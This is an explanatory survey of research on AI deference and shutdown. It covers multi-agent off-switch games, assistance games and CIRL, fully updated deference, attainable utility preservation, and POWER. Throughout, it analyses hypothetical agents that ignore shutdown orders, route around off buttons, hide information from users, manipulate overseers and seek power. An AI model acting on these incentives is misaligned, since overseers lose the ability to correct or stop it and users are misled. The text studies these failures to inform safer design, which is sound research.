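Each agent expects its own campaign to make a profit of 0.48 and the other agent's campaign to lose 0.48. Its beliefs about both profits are normal with standard deviation 1. The manager knows the true profits but is noisily rational, with β = 1. An agent on its own defers to the manager if its expected profit is at most σ²/(2β) = 0.5, so each would defer.

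The table gives the payoff that agent 1 expects, followed by the payoff that agent 2 expects.

| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 asks | Agent 2 scraps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 launches | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| Agent 1 asks | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| Agent 1 scraps | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

In a Nash equilibrium, no player can do better by changing only its own choice. Both agents asking isn't an equilibrium, because agent 1 expects 0.41 from launching and only 0.39 from asking. If agent 1 launches, agent 2 does better by launching too, which gives it 0.10 instead of 0.03. Agent 1 then has no reason to switch back, since asking would give it −0.18. Both launching is the only equilibrium without randomization, and both agents expect it to be much worse than both asking, which they value at 0.39 and 0.40.

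Agent 1 launches to limit what the manager can choose. If it launches, she can run campaign 1 alone or both campaigns. If it asks, she can also run campaign 2 alone, which agent 1 expects to lose money. Agent 2 reasons the same way once it expects agent 1 to launch.

In this game, an agent can gain by not deferring only if the manager makes mistakes. A perfectly rational manager picks the best option available to her, and an agent that asks only adds to her options. Asking is therefore at least as good as launching or scrapping, whatever the other agent does. Agrawal and colleagues state this for agents that are certain of the profits, but it also holds for uncertain agents, because an option that is at least as good in every case is at least as good on average.

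The example also relies on the agents continuing to disagree. Each knows that the other believes the opposite, yet neither becomes less sure of its own belief. Agent 1 gains only 0.02 by launching when agent 2 asks, and agent 2 already prefers to ask when agent 1 does. A slightly larger penalty on agent 1 for bypassing the manager would therefore make both asking an equilibrium. Both launching would also remain an equilibrium until the penalty exceeded about 0.08, when agent 1 would prefer to ask even if agent 2 launched.

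### Why adding up preserves deference

Deference survives if the payoff from two actions is simply the sum of their separate payoffs. A noisily rational human chooses each option with a probability proportional to e^(u/β), where u is the option's payoff. When payoffs add up, the weight on running both campaigns is

e^((u₁ + u₂)/β) = e^(u₁/β) × e^(u₂/β),

so she in effect makes two independent decisions, one about each campaign. Whatever agent 2 does adds the same amount to each of agent 1's options, and this amount cancels when agent 1 compares them. Agrawal and colleagues prove that, under additive payoffs, a group defers exactly when each member would defer alone. This holds for any number of agents and any beliefs.

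When payoffs don't add up, an agent has to consider its marginal contribution, meaning the difference its action makes to the total given what the other agent does. Agrawal and colleagues show that an agent defers when the other acts if and only if its marginal contribution would pass the test for a single agent. In the advertising example, if agent 2 launches, agent 1's contribution is

0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂ − u₂ = 0.4u₁ − 0.4u₂.

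Agent 1 expects this to be 0.4 × 0.48 + 0.4 × 0.48 = 0.384. The variance is 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32, so the threshold for deferring is 0.16, and agent 1 launches because its expected value is higher. Sharing the budget makes the stakes smaller and less uncertain, and agent 1's low estimate of the other campaign raises its estimate of its own contribution.

Deference can fail without any disagreement. Suppose two agents both believe that each action is worth 0.4 on average, with the same σ and β as before, and that doing both earns a bonus of 0.15. Each agent on its own would ask, because 0.4 is below the threshold of 0.5 for acting without asking. But if one acts without asking, the other's action adds 0.55 on average, including the bonus, so it does the same. Both acting without asking is therefore an equilibrium.

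Agrawal and colleagues conclude that additivity is a knife-edge case and that emergent failures are the norm. They report such failures for several other ways of combining payoffs, including weighted sums, maximums and minimums. "Norm" may be too strong if it suggests that most agents are affected. With a bonus of 0.15, an agent defers to the human while the other acts if its mean is between −0.65 and 0.35, instead of between −0.5 and 0.5. Agents with means from 0.35 to 0.5 stop asking, but an agent with a mean of 0.1 still asks, and some agents that would have scrapped their action now ask. A small departure from additivity removes the general guarantee but changes the behavior only of agents already close to a threshold.

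### Rivals and defenders

An earlier version of the paper by Agrawal and colleagues has an example with two nations whose AI systems detect the same cyber threat. If both systems wait for their governments, each nation gets 6, and if both act at once, each gets 3. If only one acts, its nation gets 4 and the other gets 2. Both waiting is an equilibrium, but so is both acting, because a system that expects the other to act gets 3 by acting and only 2 by waiting. Unlike the advertising agents, these systems can keep deferring if each is confident that the other will. The payoffs are illustrative, and the nations' interests differ, so neither overseer is trying to maximize their joint payoff.

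*On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) models two robots, each of which can make one of two moves or ask a human to choose for it. The robots are unsure which game they are playing, and they believe that the human chooses well with some probability. If each robot has one best move whatever the other does, a more rational human makes the robots more willing to ask. If the robots may instead have conflicting interests, then under some conditions a robot asks less as the human becomes more rational.

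This surprising second result may partly reflect the payoff table's assumption that each robot gets its own best outcome when both ask a human who chooses well. In the conflicting game that Dable-Heath and colleagues use, each robot's best outcome is worth 4 to it and 1 to the other, so no choice by the human could give both of them 4.

The same paper also models an agent that defends a computer network against an adversary. The human sees the adversary's move before she advises the defender, while the adversary doesn't know that she exists. If she always chooses well, the defender asks her whenever it is uncertain which of its moves is better. If she chooses at random, asking is never better than acting, and if she always picks the worse move, the defender never asks. These results closely match the game with one robot, probably because the adversary is unaware of her and has no reason to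 pre-empt her decision. With three moves instead of two, an unreliable human's advice helps the defender less, and the defender stops asking sooner as she becomes less reliable.

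## Assistance games over many steps

Most off-switch games end after one decision, so the AI never reuses what it learns from the overseer's answer. An assistant that works for the same person for months can use her earlier answers to predict her later ones. As its predictions improve, it gains less by asking.

### A shared reward that only one player knows

An assistance game extends the MDP to two players, a human and an AI assistant, who receive the same reward. At each step both see the state of the world and choose actions, and both actions affect the reward and the next state. The reward also depends on parameters, written θ, that describe what the human wants. The human knows θ from the start, while the assistant has only a probability distribution over θ and learns about it by watching what the human does.

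*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) introduced the model under that name. Inverse reinforcement learning is the older problem of inferring a person's reward function from her behavior. The paper changes it in two ways. First, the robot learns the human's reward in order to help her, rather than adopting it as its own, so a robot that sees her reach for coffee every morning learns to bring her coffee, not to want coffee itself. Second, the human knows that the robot is learning, so she may act differently than she would alone.

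Acting efficiently is not always the best way for a human to teach a robot her preferences. In one example, a human makes two office supplies, and a robot that watched her then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose she values a paperclip at 0.49 and a staple at 0.51. Working alone, she would make two staples, worth 1.02. If she did so here, a robot that assumed she was acting as she would alone would infer that she much prefers staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.02, but the robot infers that she is nearly indifferent and makes 50 of each, worth 50.

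Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also prove that finding the best pair of policies reduces to a problem with a single decision maker, who chooses both players' policies before the human learns θ. An optimal assistant therefore needs to track only the current state and its belief about θ. The reduced problem is still hard, but *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) makes it exponentially easier and drops the assumption that the human is rational.

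### The human as part of the environment

Rohin Shah and colleagues proposed a different reduction in 2020, which *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) uses to train an assistant. The reduction fixes the human's policy, so the assistant faces a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), an MDP whose state the agent can't fully see. The hidden part of the state is θ. The human's policy gives the probability of each of her actions for each θ, so the modeller can write her behavior into the transition probabilities. The assistant sees what she does, updates its belief about θ by Bayes' rule, and chooses the policy with the highest expected reward.

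The parcel machine's overseer was also part of its environment, but her shutdowns had nothing to do with whether the sorting was worthwhile. In an assistance game, the overseer's actions depend on the same hidden parameters as the reward, so if she objects to something, the assistant has evidence that the reward for it is low.

As in the causal diagrams, a human with a fixed policy can't adapt to the AI. A model that fixes her policy therefore leaves out her incentive to teach the AI, which is why Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made her a player in the game. Someone also has to specify the fixed policy, and an assistant trained with an inaccurate one may misinterpret the real person.

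### Three mornings of newsletters

Suppose that each morning an email assistant can delete the day's newsletters without asking, ask the user and do as she says, or leave them alone. Deleting them is worth +10 if she wants them gone and −10 if she reads them, and leaving them alone is worth 0. Her taste doesn't change. She answers correctly 90% of the time, and the assistant learns about her taste only by asking.

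If b is the probability it gives to her wanting them deleted, deleting without asking is worth 20b − 10. Asking is worth 10 × 0.9b − 10 × 0.1(1 − b), or 10b − 1. So

Δ = the smaller of 10b − 1 and 9 − 10b,

which is positive when b is between 10% and 90%. Say the assistant starts at 20%, and she answers yes on the first two mornings.

| Morning | Belief that she wants them deleted | Value of deleting without asking | Value of asking | Δ |
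|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | −6.0 | 1.0 | +1.0 |
| 2 | 69% | 3.8 | 5.9 | +2.1 |
| 3 | 95% | 9.1 | 8.5 | −0.5 |

On the third morning, the assistant does better by deleting the newsletters without asking. If it asked and she said no, its belief that she wants them deleted would only fall back to 69%, and it would treat her answer as a mistake. Her veto can no longer change its decision, even though her error rate is the same as on the first morning.

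Each of these values covers only one morning. Her answers on the first two mornings are also useful later, which is a further reason to ask then. If the game ends on the third morning, an answer that day has no later use. The assistant chooses correctly given its probabilities, but about 5% of the users who say yes twice will lose newsletters they wanted.

### Fully updated deference

Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI calls this the problem of fully updated deference. According to Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), MIRI raised it to persuade the Center for Human-Compatible AI, Russell's group at Berkeley, that the center's preferred approach to AI safety wouldn't work.

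Yudkowsky's argument applies even before the AI has learned anything. Suppose an AI thinks that three goals are equally likely to be the right one, and that people know which it is. If it picks one and pursues it, it achieves 10 with probability 1/3, or 3.3 on average. If it lets people shut it down, they pursue the right goal themselves, less skilfully, and achieve 5. With only these options, Δ is 5 − 3.3 = +1.7 and the AI accepts shutdown. But it may also be able to avoid shutdown, watch people until it knows the goal, and then pursue that goal, achieving 9. Δ is then 5 − 9 = −4, so an AI that foresees its own learning has a reason to resist shutdown now.

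Designers might try to block this by making the AI believe that it can't learn the goal by watching people. But then the AI would also learn nothing about the goal from a person's decision to shut it down, so it would have no reason to defer.

Defenders of assistance games reply that it matters whether the AI is right. If its prior gave some probability to the true goal and its model of people is accurate, then carrying on is better for them, and shutting it down would be a mistake. Harm comes from an AI that is confident and wrong, and the fault lies in its prior or its model of people rather than in its learning. This seems mathematically correct, but the main reason to have an off switch is that the prior or the model might be wrong.

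Another reply is that an assistant may take a long time to fully learn what people want, so it could stay uncertain for as long as it matters. This helps only while asking people remains more useful to the assistant than finding things out without their consent.

Hadfield-Menell's point that preferences may drift is a more lasting reason for the assistant to defer. If there is a 10% chance that the newsletter reader's taste changed overnight after her second yes, the assistant's belief drops from 95% to 86%, and Δ on the third morning is +0.4 instead of −0.5. This happens only if the designers built the possibility of change into the assistant's model.

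### Following orders or inferring wishes

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives an order from a human in each round and either obeys or takes the action that is best under its estimate of her preferences. Milli and colleagues prove that a robot that acts on its correctly updated belief earns at least as much in every round as one that always obeys. The two behave identically only if the human is perfectly rational. They call the difference in reward the "autonomy advantage". It measures the gain from not simply obeying, so it points in the opposite direction from Δ.

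In the simulations, the robot chooses among ten actions described by ten features. It obeys less as it learns, until it follows only the orders that are best. When the human makes more errors, the robot's eventual advantage is larger, but it takes longer to reach because her orders are noisier evidence of what she wants.

These results change if the robot has the wrong list of features. For example, a kitchen robot that describes meals by price and flavor but not allergens will mistake its owner's attempts to avoid an allergen for errors and override them. Milli and colleagues find that a robot with missing features obeys less than it should and can do worse than a blindly obedient one. A robot with irrelevant extra features obeys more than it needs to but still does better than a blindly obedient one. They therefore advise designers to err toward including extra features.

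They also propose a test for missing features. The robot obeys every order for the first ten rounds, then checks for each round whether it would have chosen to follow the order if it had seen only that one. With the right features, it nearly always would have. If it often would not have, the robot keeps obeying. The test works for a robot that ignores its prior and acts on the preferences that make the human's orders most probable. Being wrong about how error-prone the human is doesn't change how this simpler robot acts, but it does change how the theoretically optimal robot acts.

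### An assistant with a sign error

Carey (2017) objects that errors can also occur where no such test would detect them. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (CIRL stands for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning) describes a game in which an assistant chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one. The risky action is worth 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1, and the two values of θ are equally likely. The human knows θ and recommends an action. But in one case out of ten, a programming error has reversed a sign in the assistant's reward function, so the assistant values the risky action at 2 if θ is 0 and 54 if θ is 1.

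The faulty assistant takes the risky action whatever she recommends and whatever it believes about θ. In 5% of cases the assistant is faulty and θ is 1. She loses 50 in each of these cases, which lowers her expected payoff by 2.5. The other cases add at most 1.45 to her expected payoff, so the game's value to her is at most −1.05.

Carey then gives her a chance to order a shutdown before the harm occurs. To the faulty assistant, shutting down is worth 0 and continuing is worth at least 2, so Δ is −2 or lower and it ignores her. Its uncertainty about θ doesn't make it obey, because neither value of θ makes shutdown the better option.

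If the designers hard-code the assistant to shut down on command, the human can always recommend the safe action and order a shutdown if the assistant doesn't take it. This earns 1 with a working assistant and 0 with a faulty one, or 0.9 on average. But the override works only if the assistant reaches the point where the human can use it. When Carey adds a route around the button, the faulty assistant takes it. Rewarding the assistant for accepting shutdown has the same problem as in the model of Soares and colleagues. Too large a reward makes even the working assistant shut down, and a simple version of Armstrong's compensation fails if avoiding the button brings a small gain, for instance because the assistant can reuse the button's parts.

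Milli and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover these cases because it assumes the robot's updated belief is correct. Their test for missing features doesn't catch every error either. Carey describes an assistant that can't tell a good action from a bad one and records both as the same action. It predicts the human's choices perfectly during the trial period, then performs the bad action forever.

These are constructed cases with one very large loss, so they show that the failure is possible but not how often it would occur. The assistant also gives no probability to an error in its own code. An assistant that did could treat her objections as evidence of a bug. Carey replies that it would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, which is intractable. He would prefer a small, verified module that carries out shutdown commands, in a system with no incentive to disable it. *AGI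 Safety Literature Review* (2018) sums up the dispute as whether it is a feature or a bug when an agent ignores shutdown commands from a fallible human. It can be either, depending on whether the agent's model is right, and the agent can't always tell.

### Reading actions as messages

A mistaken prior can also prevent correction when the reward function has no bug. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026), a human and a robot build one of two shapes from blocks. Two blocks are already in place, and each player adds one. The first shape needs both new blocks at the side, while the second needs one at the side and one on top, in either order.

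Suppose she wants the first shape and puts her block at the side. A robot that interprets her action literally, as if she were working alone, reasons that she would always do this if she wanted the first shape and half the time if she wanted the second. If it gave the first shape probability b beforehand, it now gives it probability 2b/(1 + b). When b is below 1/3, this is still less than one half, so the robot puts its block on top and completes the wrong shape. If she puts her block on top instead, the robot becomes certain that she wants the second shape, so neither move gets her the first one.

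To fix this, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac propose a robot that assumes the person chose her action with its reaction in mind. Since only a side block can help somebody who wants the first shape, the robot treats a side block as a request for that shape and a top block as a request for the other. She can then steer the robot whatever its prior. They argue that this makes the robot more responsive even if its model of her is inaccurate. But somebody who wants the second shape and isn't thinking about the robot will start at the side half the time, and the robot will then build the wrong shape.

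### When shutdown lasts and questions take effort

*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) extends the original off-switch game to many rounds and relaxes its assumptions one at a time. In one example, the game lasts 100 rounds and the robot has two possible actions. It proposes the first, and the human tells it to shut off. The robot correctly infers that this action is harmful. In a game with one round it would shut off, but it has 99 rounds left in which the other action might prove useful. It therefore ignores the instruction, does nothing for that round, and proposes the other action in the next.

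Freedman and Gleave restore obedience by giving the human a third answer, "wait", which blocks the proposal without ending the game. If she says "shut off" when she could have said "wait", the robot can infer that neither action is any good. The inference relies on her using the two answers as the robot expects.

Human error also matters more over many rounds, because people find long plans harder to judge than single actions. The AI can ask about one small step at a time, but then it has to ask many questions. Freedman and Gleave imagine a household robot that asks, before it picks up each mug or touches each cushion, whether it should shut off. An optimal robot would weigh the human's effort in answering against the value of the answer, and would sometimes act without asking.

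The newsletter assistant illustrates this balance. Suppose each question lowers the user's payoff by 2.5 because of lost time. Asking on the first morning is then worth 1 − 2.5 = −1.5 that day, but a yes makes the next two mornings more valuable, and the whole plan is worth about +0.9. The assistant still asks on the first two mornings, and would stop on the third in any case. Learning therefore gives the assistant a reason to seek oversight early on, but that reason disappears once it has learned enough.

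Freedman and Gleave are somewhat reassured by how their robots fail, because the robots usually pause or wait for more information and seldom carry out the action that the human has just rejected. A commenter on their post objected that a fallible human does little harm if the robot knows exactly how she errs, and that the serious failures come from the robot having a wrong model of her. Carey's faulty assistant, which does carry out the rejected action, supports this objection.

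### Hiding things from the human

An overseer's influence also depends on what she can see. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) studies games where neither player sees everything, and asks when an assistant that shares the human's goals would limit her view. An action interferes with her observations if another action available to the assistant would have the same effects on the world and the reward but give her strictly more information. One signal carries more information than another if she could produce the second from the first, perhaps by adding noise, without knowing the true state.

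They find three incentives to interfere:

- **Passing on what the assistant knows.** A user asks for a list of available versions of a software package. The assistant knows which versions are compatible with her other software but can't tell her, so it hides the incompatible ones, and she picks a version that works.
- **Finding out what she wants.** A user chooses between two computers for a job, and both are optimized for ordinary processors. The assistant makes one appear to be optimized for graphics processors. Her choice reveals which kind she prefers, which helps it to schedule later jobs.
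- **Reducing her mistakes.** A user must choose between two command options. The worse one is worth 0 and the better one is worth 1 or 7, with equal probability. The assistant can show her the full manual, which gives the exact values, or a summary that says only which option is better.

In the third case, a noisily rational user with β = 1 earns about 3.86 on average with the manual. She almost never errs when 7 is at stake, but errs 27% of the time when only 1 is at stake. With the summary, she always sees an expected difference of 4, errs about 2% of the time, and earns 3.93. This result depends on her errors following the noisily rational formula.

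If the assistant can tell the human everything it has observed, the first incentive disappears. The second remains, because in that case the human has the information to share. If both players can send messages, there is an optimal pair of policies in which the assistant doesn't interfere and the human takes what she sees at face value. Neither kind of communication removes the third incentive, which can arise when neither player has private information. Emmons and colleagues add that real messages take time and that people may not understand them.

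A user who knows that the assistant hides exactly the incompatible versions of a package learns more from the shortened list than from the full one. If she doesn't know why versions are missing, hiding them looks like a loss of information. Emmons and colleagues therefore also define interference for whole policies, taking into account what she can infer from the assistant's strategy. They prove that every such game has an optimal pair of policies without interference in this sense. The human's policy in that pair may be unnatural, however. In the computer example, she might have to choose a machine she likes less to signal her general preference.

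Emmons and colleagues also simulated a shopping game 30,000 times per setting. Each of five products has two attributes, and its value is their sum. The human sees one attribute of every product. The assistant sees the other attribute of some products and can hide products from her. When she chooses almost at random, the assistant does best to hide four of the five. When she is more reliable, hiding too many wastes what she knows. The assistant gains nothing by hiding products if it has no private observations, and it gains by hiding more products as its private observations increase.

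The assistant hides this information to benefit the human, whose reward it shares. But a user who is shown only one product has no influence over the choice, and an assistant with a wrong estimate of her reward could steer her in the same way. Emmons and colleagues suggest that designers could make systems disclose their interference and let users override it.

### Solving a large game

For years, researchers could solve assistance games only with around ten possible goals or fewer. Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant to help people build houses in a Minecraft-like world. Only the human sees the blueprint. The world is an 11 by 10 by 10 grid whose cells can each hold any of ten block types, which allows more than 10^400 possible goals. Both players gain 1 point for each correct change to the grid and lose 1 for each incorrect change.

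A standard reinforcement learning algorithm, PPO, mostly learned to build little or nothing, because the assistant's early guesses were usually wrong and lost points. Laidlaw and colleagues instead developed AssistanceZero, which separates prediction from planning. A neural network predicts the goal and the human's next actions, and the system uses those predictions to search ahead, as the game-playing system AlphaZero does. They trained it with a simulated human that combined imitation of recorded players with planning.

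With this simulated human, the assistant built about 26% of the house and cut the human's building actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate an expert helper built about 3%. Real participants rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for a human expert. They were impressed by how it responded to corrections. When a participant broke one or two misplaced blocks, the assistant often broke the rest.

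The experiment measured how much the assistant helped. The assistant could only move, place blocks, break blocks or do nothing. The human had no off switch and gave no orders, so the experiment didn't test whether the assistant would defer to an instruction that conflicted with its confident prediction. The assistant's response to corrections shows that it treats her actions as evidence about the goal, which makes Δ positive early in the newsletter example. That response doesn't show what the assistant would do after enough evidence had accumulated against her.

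To help PPO learn, Laidlaw and colleagues tried rewarding the assistant only for the blocks it placed itself. They warn that this no longer solves the assistance game and could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by preventing the human from acting and placing the blocks itself. With the shared reward, a correct block is worth the same whoever places it.

More recently, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues gave the first provably efficient learning algorithms for repeated assistance games, in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*. They measure "assistance regret", the gap between the reward the human and assistant collect and what the best joint policies would have collected in hindsight. An assistant could score well on this measure and still stop asking, as the newsletter assistant does on the third morning.

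## Measuring how much influence humans keep

A shared reward gives an agent no credit for preserving the human's influence in itself. Designers could instead measure that influence and include it in the agent's objective. The effect depends largely on whose abilities the measure counts, and the best-known proposal counts the agent's own.

### Penalizing the agent for changing its own abilities

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) assumes that designers will get the reward function wrong at first and correct it later. The correction comes too late if the agent has already broken something valuable. The paper's method, attainable utility preservation, penalizes the agent for any action that changes its ability to pursue other goals.

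The designers supply a set of auxiliary reward functions. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the attainable utility of auxiliary goal i, the most discounted reward the agent could collect for that goal if it took action a in state s and then pursued the goal optimally. The penalty compares this with doing nothing, written ∅, and adds up the differences over all the auxiliary goals:

Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

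The agent then maximizes

R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s),

where R is the reward for its task and Scale(s) is the sum of the Qᵢ(s, ∅). The weight λ loosely expresses how far the designers suspect that R is wrong.

The auxiliary goals don't have to resemble the goal the designers should have specified. Turner and colleagues chose theirs at random, and five were enough to prevent side effects. They take this as evidence that a change in an agent's ability to achieve one goal usually changes its ability to achieve others. For example, a robot that wedges a crate into a corner becomes worse at almost everything that involves the crate or the corner.

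The penalty covers increases in ability as well as decreases so that it discourages the agent from evading shutdown. If doing nothing would lead to the agent being switched off, hiding from its overseers raises its attainable utility for nearly every goal, so penalizing only decreases would not deter it from hiding.

Turner and colleagues tested the method in five small gridworlds. In each, the agent earns 1 for its task and loses 2 on a hidden score for a particular side effect: pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling an off switch, rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt and then putting it back, or stopping a pallet on its way to somebody. They also tested versions of the method with one design choice changed.

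| Agent | Leaves the off switch alone | Other worlds it fails |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | No | Crate, person |
| Full method, looking several steps ahead | Yes | None |
| Compares only one step ahead | No | None |
| Penalizes only decreases | No | None |
| Compares with the starting state | No | Pallet |
| Compares with never having acted at all | Yes | Vase |

If an agent's penalty depends on how the world differs from one where it never acted, then after rescuing a vase that would have broken, it receives a penalty for as long as the vase is intact, so it puts the vase back. The full method compares acting with not acting from the current step onward, so the agent receives a penalty for the rescue only once.

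In the off-switch world, the episode ends after two steps unless the agent disables the switch, so leaving the switch alone is worth 0. An agent without a penalty gets 1 by disabling the switch and going to the goal, so its incentive to defer, Δ, is about −1. The experiments used λ = 0.67. Reaching the goal also ends the episode, and the agent can then no longer pursue any auxiliary goal, so that step alone incurs the full penalty of 0.67 and leaves a reward of 0.33.

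Whether the agent then disables the switch depends on how far ahead it looks. Suppose an auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on, with the discount factor of 0.996 from the experiments. The goal's value is 250 if the agent disables the switch now and 249 if it waits one step, because it could still disable the switch on the next step. The penalty is 1/249, which is almost nothing, and Δ is about −0.33. If the agent instead compares disabling the switch and then standing still with standing still throughout, it stays on in the first case and is shut off in the second. This lowers the value of disabling the switch by roughly another 0.67, the best alternative is worth about −0.34, and Δ is about +0.34.

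The method can make deference optimal in a world where the agent knows exactly what the switch does and plans past the moment of shutdown. But it also makes the agent passive. With λ above 1, the agent never reaches the goal in any of these worlds. Turner's dissertation reports that the method also works in much larger environments based on Conway's Game of Life, with little extra computation and no loss on the intended task, though these tests concerned side effects rather than deference.

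The penalty doesn't refer to humans, so the designers don't have to tell the agent which parts of the world are people. But it protects the overseer's influence only where losing that influence would change what the agent itself could do. If the agent locks her out of a spare control panel that it doesn't expect her to use, what it could do hardly changes, so the penalty is close to zero even though she has lost a means of stopping the agent.

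### POWER with other players

Turner defined a single agent's POWER as roughly its average attainable utility over many possible goals. *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, a 2021 post by Stavrianos written under Turner's mentorship, extends this definition to games with several players. Each player has a goal drawn from a known distribution, and a strategy for each goal it might have. A player's POWER is the highest expected reward it could get by changing its action while the other players keep their strategies, averaged over its possible goals.

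In this example, a machine tries to leave a building by the front or back door, and an overseer can watch only one door. Each cell lists the overseer's payoff first.

| | Machine uses the front | Machine uses the back |
|---|---|---|
| She watches the front | 10, 0 | 0, 10 |
| She watches the back | 0, 10 | 10, 0 |

The payoffs always add up to 10, so this is a constant-sum game. Each player has only one goal, so POWER doesn't need to be averaged over goals. Each player's POWER depends on the other's strategy.

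| She watches the front | Machine uses the front | Her POWER | Machine's POWER | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | Always | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 80% of the time | 70% of the time | 7 | 8 | 15 |
| 80% of the time | 50% of the time | 5 | 8 | 13 |
| 50% of the time | 50% of the time | 5 | 5 | 10 |

Stavrianos proves that in a constant-sum game the players' POWER adds up to at least the constant, and equals it if and only if they are in a Nash equilibrium. Away from equilibrium, at least one player is making a mistake. That player's POWER includes the reward from correcting the mistake, and the other players' POWER includes the reward from exploiting it, so the sum counts the same reward twice. When the overseer in the table stops favoring the front door, her POWER stays at 5 and the machine's falls from 8 to 5.

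As players improve, POWER becomes scarce, and at equilibrium one side can gain it only at the other's expense. A machine in this game gains by removing the overseer's options. If it could block her view of the back door, it would always leave that way and get 10 instead of the 5 it gets at equilibrium, so Δ is −5.

The result changes when the machine and the overseer share a payoff. Suppose the machine delivers parcels and needs the overseer at the door to take them in, so both get 10 if they choose the same door and 0 if they don't. If both always go to the front door, each has a POWER of 10. Blocking one of the overseer's doors can never raise the best payoff they could reach together.

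Stavrianos suspects that when players have identical rewards, the sum of their POWER equals the sum of the most each could have. This needs a condition on the players' strategies, because if the overseer and the delivery machine each pick a door at random, each has a POWER of only 5 and neither can do better by changing only its own strategy. Still, the two kinds of game suggest a spectrum, and Stavrianos and Turner's power-scarcity hypothesis is that POWER becomes scarcer as the players' goals diverge. A follow-up project looked for a way to measure how far players' goals agree in any game, but it didn't establish the link to POWER.

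One reader of the post found the theorem pretty obvious, since playing a constant-sum game better leaves the other players less room. Turner replied that he had first guessed that POWER would always add up to the constant, and that he didn't believe the theorem when Stavrianos proposed it. The reader then became somewhat more interested, mainly because of the double counting.

### The catastrophic convergence conjecture

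In his earlier blog post *The Catastrophic Convergence Conjecture*, Turner conjectured that "unaligned goals tend to have catastrophe-inducing optimal policies because of power-seeking incentives." A reward function counts as aligned if every policy that is optimal for it, and stays optimal as the agent cares more about the future, does what people want.

Turner lists exceptions to the conjecture. A reward function whose only optimal policy is to do nothing is unaligned but harmless. One that rewards hurting people for its own sake would lead to catastrophe even without an incentive to gain power.

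The conjecture combines several claims, and the formal results address only some of them. Turner's single-agent theorem supports the claim that optimal policies for most goals keep the agent's options open. The constant-sum theorem supports the further step from one player's gain to another's loss, but only for players whose interests are exactly opposed. Neither shows that an agent whose goal merely differs from people's goals ends up in something like a constant-sum game with them, since they come into conflict only when they need the same thing.

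### A human and an AI on a grid

Harris, a co-founder of Gladstone AI, studied this middle ground in several posts in October 2022, with help from Simon Suo. Two agents, representing a human and an AI, move around a three-by-three grid. The human learns first while the AI moves at random, as though she were alone in nature. Her policy then stays fixed while the AI learns its best response to it, on the assumption that an AI learns far faster than people do. Repeating this for many pairs of reward functions gives each agent's POWER at each of the 81 combinations of positions.

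When the human and the AI always have the same reward function, their POWER is identical in every position. The human's POWER is slightly higher with the AI in the center and herself in a corner (0.921) than the other way round (0.914), because the AI uses the freedom of movement better on her behalf. When their reward functions are unrelated, the correlation between her POWER and the AI's is about −0.5. Positions that give the AI more options are on average worse for her, even though their rewards are not opposed. Harris had to give their rewards a correlation of about 0.2 to bring the POWER correlation up to zero.

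This supports the scarcity hypothesis in a setting where the agents can pass through each other and so can't block each other. The conflict seems to come from the rewards. Each agent gets a separate random reward for every combination of positions, so the human cares as much about where the AI stands as about where she stands herself. If each agent cared only about its own square, the AI's movements would not affect her. The figure of 0.2 also depends on how the experimenters blended shared and unrelated rewards. In the last post of the series, Harris used a larger grid and barred the agents from occupying the same square, which made the conflict stronger. This setup is closer to the real worry, in which people and machines compete for the same land or electricity.

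The human's behavior is also fixed, so she never adapts to the AI. The experiment therefore describes a takeover that has already happened more than a contest for control.

### Counting the ways she can change the AI

POWER covers everything a player might want. An overseer's influence over the AI itself is narrower, and Turner (2021), in *Formalizing Policy-Modification Corrigibility*, proposed a way to measure it. Corrigibility in this sense is

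the maximum, over all probability distributions on the human's policies, of I(human's policy now; AI's policy at a later time n),

given the current state and the AI's current policy. I stands for mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing one thing tells you about another. The definition borrows from empowerment, a measure of how much information an agent's actions can carry into the later state of its environment.

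If an overseer at a terminal can reliably install any of eight policies, the AI scores log₂ 8 = 3 bits. It scores 0 if it first disables the terminal, or if it manipulates her into installing the same policy whatever she had wanted. Honest persuasion doesn't lower the score, because she could still have ignored it. In Turner's example, a shopper who buys red shoes only if she likes red has at most been persuaded, but one who would buy them whatever her taste has been manipulated.

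The score doesn't measure whether her influence is useful to her. An AI that always did the opposite of what she typed would still score 3 bits, since its policy would still depend on hers. An AI that killed her just before carrying out her last change would also score 3 bits. Turner says the measure would not be safe for a smart AI to optimize.

Readers of the post went further:

- Suppose there are 10³⁰ good policies and 10⁵⁰ bad ones. A free choice among the bad ones scores about 166 bits, and a free choice among the good ones about 100, so the AI does better by offering her only bad options.
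- The maximum ranges over all the policies the human could follow, including ones she never would. An AI that promised to do whatever she asked as long as she first entered a torture chamber could score very highly.
- An AI could let her rewrite its behavior only in situations that will never arise.
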